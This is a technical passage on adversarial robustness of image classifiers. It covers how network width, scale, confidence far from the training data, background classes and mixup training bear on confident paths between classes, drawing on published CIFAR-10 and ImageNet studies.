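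The boxes around all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images together fill less than one part in 10³⁶⁰⁰ of the input space. If two photographs differ by 80 grey levels per pixel, the image halfway between them is 40 levels from each, ten times the ImageNet limit. The training objective never includes such an input. A network may generalise beyond the boxes, but a blue path can also run just outside a box that is red throughout.

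The robust ResNet-50 that Balasubramanian and colleagues tested is consistent with this. Adversarial training, which covered changes of up to 4 grey levels, had pushed the ends of the paths further than that from the target photographs. The paths were still straight, and the network's confidence remained high along them.

Larger boxes would push them further, but some boxes already contain images that show another class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under attack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence.

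By this standard, 727 images were invalid, about 7 per cent of the test set. For 39 per cent of those, most of the panel chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of that class. The panel was small and the attacks targeted an unusually robust network, but the result still means that it is sometimes wrong to require a stable label within 8 grey levels. A box large enough to reach the middle of a cross-fade would contain many more such images.

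### Width and robustness in experiments

According to Wu and colleagues, a 2018 paper on adversarial training by Madry and colleagues made a residual network ten times as wide and found that both its ordinary and its robust accuracy improved markedly. Madry and colleagues reasoned that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary because the boundary has to keep some distance from every image.

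Wu and colleagues examined this more closely on CIFAR-10. They trained 34-layer WideResNets, whose widening factor multiplies the number of channels in most layers. Their training method was TRADES, which replaces the difference between the two losses with a measure of how much the predicted confidences change. For each widening factor they tried six values of λ, repeated every run three times, and attacked the test images with 20 gradient steps. They measured accuracy and stability, which is the share of images whose predicted label the attack could not change, whether or not that label was correct. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if its label is both correct and stable.

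| Widening factor | λ | Ordinary accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

With λ fixed at 6, wider networks were more accurate but slightly less stable. A larger λ restored the stability, and the widest network then had the highest robust accuracy. Increasing the width factor from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 7.6 points, but doubling it to 10 added only 0.8. Stability at the best λ was practically the same for all three widths, so almost all of the benefit came from labelling more unperturbed images correctly. By this measure, widening did not move the boundaries away from more of the images.

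Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is at most of order √(mH) in a network with H layers of width m. They use this bound to explain why wide networks are less stable, but the gradient does not necessarily grow with width just because its upper limit does. Their measurements are better evidence, because the steepest gradients they found near the training images were generally larger in wider networks.

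Comparing these networks doesn't test the advice to make a network wider than the input dimension, because all of them already are. Even with a widening factor of 1, the first layer of a WideResNet has 16 channels at 32 × 32 positions, or 16,384 values, compared with 3,072 in the input.

### Larger networks and current benchmarks

Bartoldson and colleagues varied size on a much larger scale. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack with formulas such as

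A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A larger network reduces only the first term, more data reduce only the second, and E remains however large both become. The researchers predict from such fits that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 per cent. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

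Width alone is a poor guide, as two of their networks show. One had half the widening factor and under a third of the weights of the previous record holder, but with the same training compute it reached 71.6 per cent, against the record holder's 70.7 per cent. It was also slightly deeper and trained on more data. The other, the best in the study, had 94 layers and a widening factor of 16, and reached 73.7 per cent.

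Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with the same attacks. The best CIFAR-10 model for changes of up to 8 grey levels labels 93.6 per cent of ordinary test images correctly and 75.3 per cent under attack. So for about 18 per cent of the images, the label is correct but an attack within the limit can change it. On ImageNet, with half that limit, 30 models average 46.7 per cent accuracy under attack. The robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images than ordinary versions of the same or similar architectures, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

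*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a more favourable trend, with attack success falling by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. But that figure averages over random perturbations, masks, corrupted pictures and artistic renditions. A random change rarely produces the nearest input with another label, so this trend is weak evidence about margins.

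Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks by measuring how far gradient steps had to move random noise before a network confidently assigned it to a class. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the average squared distance was close to zero for the least robust networks and about 600 for the most robust. The average squared distance between two images of random noise is 512. In a very robust network, a confident path may therefore have to avoid most noise, although the search could have missed confidently classified images closer to the noise. Robustness has to be high to have much effect. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, the confident images of each class still varied in at least 1,397 of 3,072 directions.

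None of these studies looked for linking paths, so none measured how the paths depend on width. The two-dimensional experiment remains the closest test, because the separate regions are visible in a plot. Robust accuracy can't replace such a test, because it can rise while every path still exists further from the data.

### Low confidence far from the data

A network could keep its paths and still be less confident along them, but ordinary training does not lower this confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that in networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU, multiplying almost any input x by a growing factor α makes the confidence in some class approach 1.

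Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of convex pieces, and within each piece every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The inputs αx form a ray from the origin. A ray that leaves a convex piece can never return to it, so after a finite number of crossings it stays in one last piece. There the lead of class k over class l is

α(vₖ − vₗ) · x + aₖ − aₗ

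where v and a are the weights and constants for that piece. The constants do not change, while the first term grows in proportion to α. If vₖ · x is 2 and vₗ · x is 1, with constants of −5 and 0, the lead is α − 5. With two classes, the confidence in class k is then only 0.02 at α = 1, but 0.993 at α = 10. The proof excludes directions in which the top two classes tie, and pieces in which two classes have identical weights.

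In the worked example, blue leads by 0.01 at a height of 50 above the red block, but by 6.1 at a height of 400, where its confidence is 0.998. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would therefore miss a path that runs far enough out.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to valid images. To test whether the effect survives this limit, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network's confidence reached 99.9 per cent, then moved every value back into the permitted range. The network's confidence was still above 95 per cent for 99.9 per cent of the resulting images.

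Their remedy is to add as many noise images to the training set as there are real ones, and to penalise the network's highest confidence on each noise image. A stricter version, similar to adversarial training, searches around each noise image by changing every pixel value by up to 0.3 of the full range, and penalises the highest confidence it finds. The table shows the average confidence in the predicted class for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible value is 0.1.

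| Inputs | Ordinary training | Penalty on noise | Penalty around noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 images | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

The stricter training nearly eliminated confident predictions around noise without increasing the test error. It also reduced, from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent, the share of scaled and clipped noise images that the network classified with more than 95 per cent confidence. But it had no effect on the network's confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, even though they show objects outside the ten classes. The known linking paths mostly run through blends of photographs, which probably resemble photographs more than noise. Hein and colleagues did not measure confidence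 on such blends.

This training is meant to lower the classifier's confidence, so a path through noise can still exist and keep its label, but with lower confidence. Straight paths between photographs may not change at all.

Radial basis function networks offer a stronger guarantee. Each logit is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training image. Far from all training images, the bumps shrink towards zero, so the logits become nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a confidence of about 1/K. Any path on which confidence stays above one half must therefore stay within a certain distance of the training images. Hein and colleagues say that getting a similar guarantee for a class of ordinary neural networks is a very important open problem.

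### A background class

The background class that Nguyen and colleagues propose would affect whether paths exist, because inputs between two groups would get their own label. Far from the data, some class wins with full confidence, according to the scaling argument. A confidence threshold would not reject those inputs, but the winning class can be the background class. The advice about width is most clearly useful here, because background can surround a group completely only if the network has a layer wider than the input (or an output layer with more classes than input values), by the theorem of Beise and colleagues on unbounded regions.

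Nguyen and colleagues argue for a background class but did not train a network with one. In the noise experiment, Hein and colleagues penalised confidence only on the noise images, and an attacker could still raise it to 0.985 on nearby images. A background class trained only on samples may have similar gaps, and a single gap is enough for a path. Searching for the worst case around each background example could close gaps near those examples, but not gaps farther away.

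The choice of background examples would also matter. If they were noise, cross-fades between photographs might keep their labels. Labeling the cross-fades as background could break the straight paths, but that label would be wrong whenever a blend of two photographs from the same class still shows that class.

### Training on blends

Mixup, a widely used training method, also adds cross-fades to the training data, but it gives them blended labels. For images a and b, the input (1 − t)a + tb has a target confidence of 1 − t for a's class and t for b's class. If both images belong to the same class, the target is full confidence in that class along the whole line. Mixup therefore encourages straight, confident connections within a class, whether or not the class's true region is connected.

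On the strip, the blend halfway between blue inputs at −1.5 and 1.5 lies at 0, in the middle of the red block. Mixup labels that point blue, while the training data there are labeled red. Photographs rarely produce this conflict, since a blend of two goose photographs seldom looks like a terrier. When it doesn't, no training data counteract the connection between the two geese.

Between images of different classes, mixup's targets discourage linking paths. Halfway from a goose to a terrier, the target confidence in "goose" is one half, and at the terrier it is zero. The lines that Level Set Traversal finds violate these targets, but they end at a slightly altered terrier. Mixup sets targets for exact blends and does not search for the worst perturbation around them, so small changes could still keep the label at "goose". Mixup could change how straight the paths are and how confident the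 network is along them, but there is little reason to expect it to keep paths away from natural images.

The published training recipes for ConvNeXt and Swin networks include mixup. Mixup might help explain why the first patch was more often enough in ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-T than in the older convolutional networks that Swaminathan and Akgün tested. But the networks also differ in architecture and other aspects of training.
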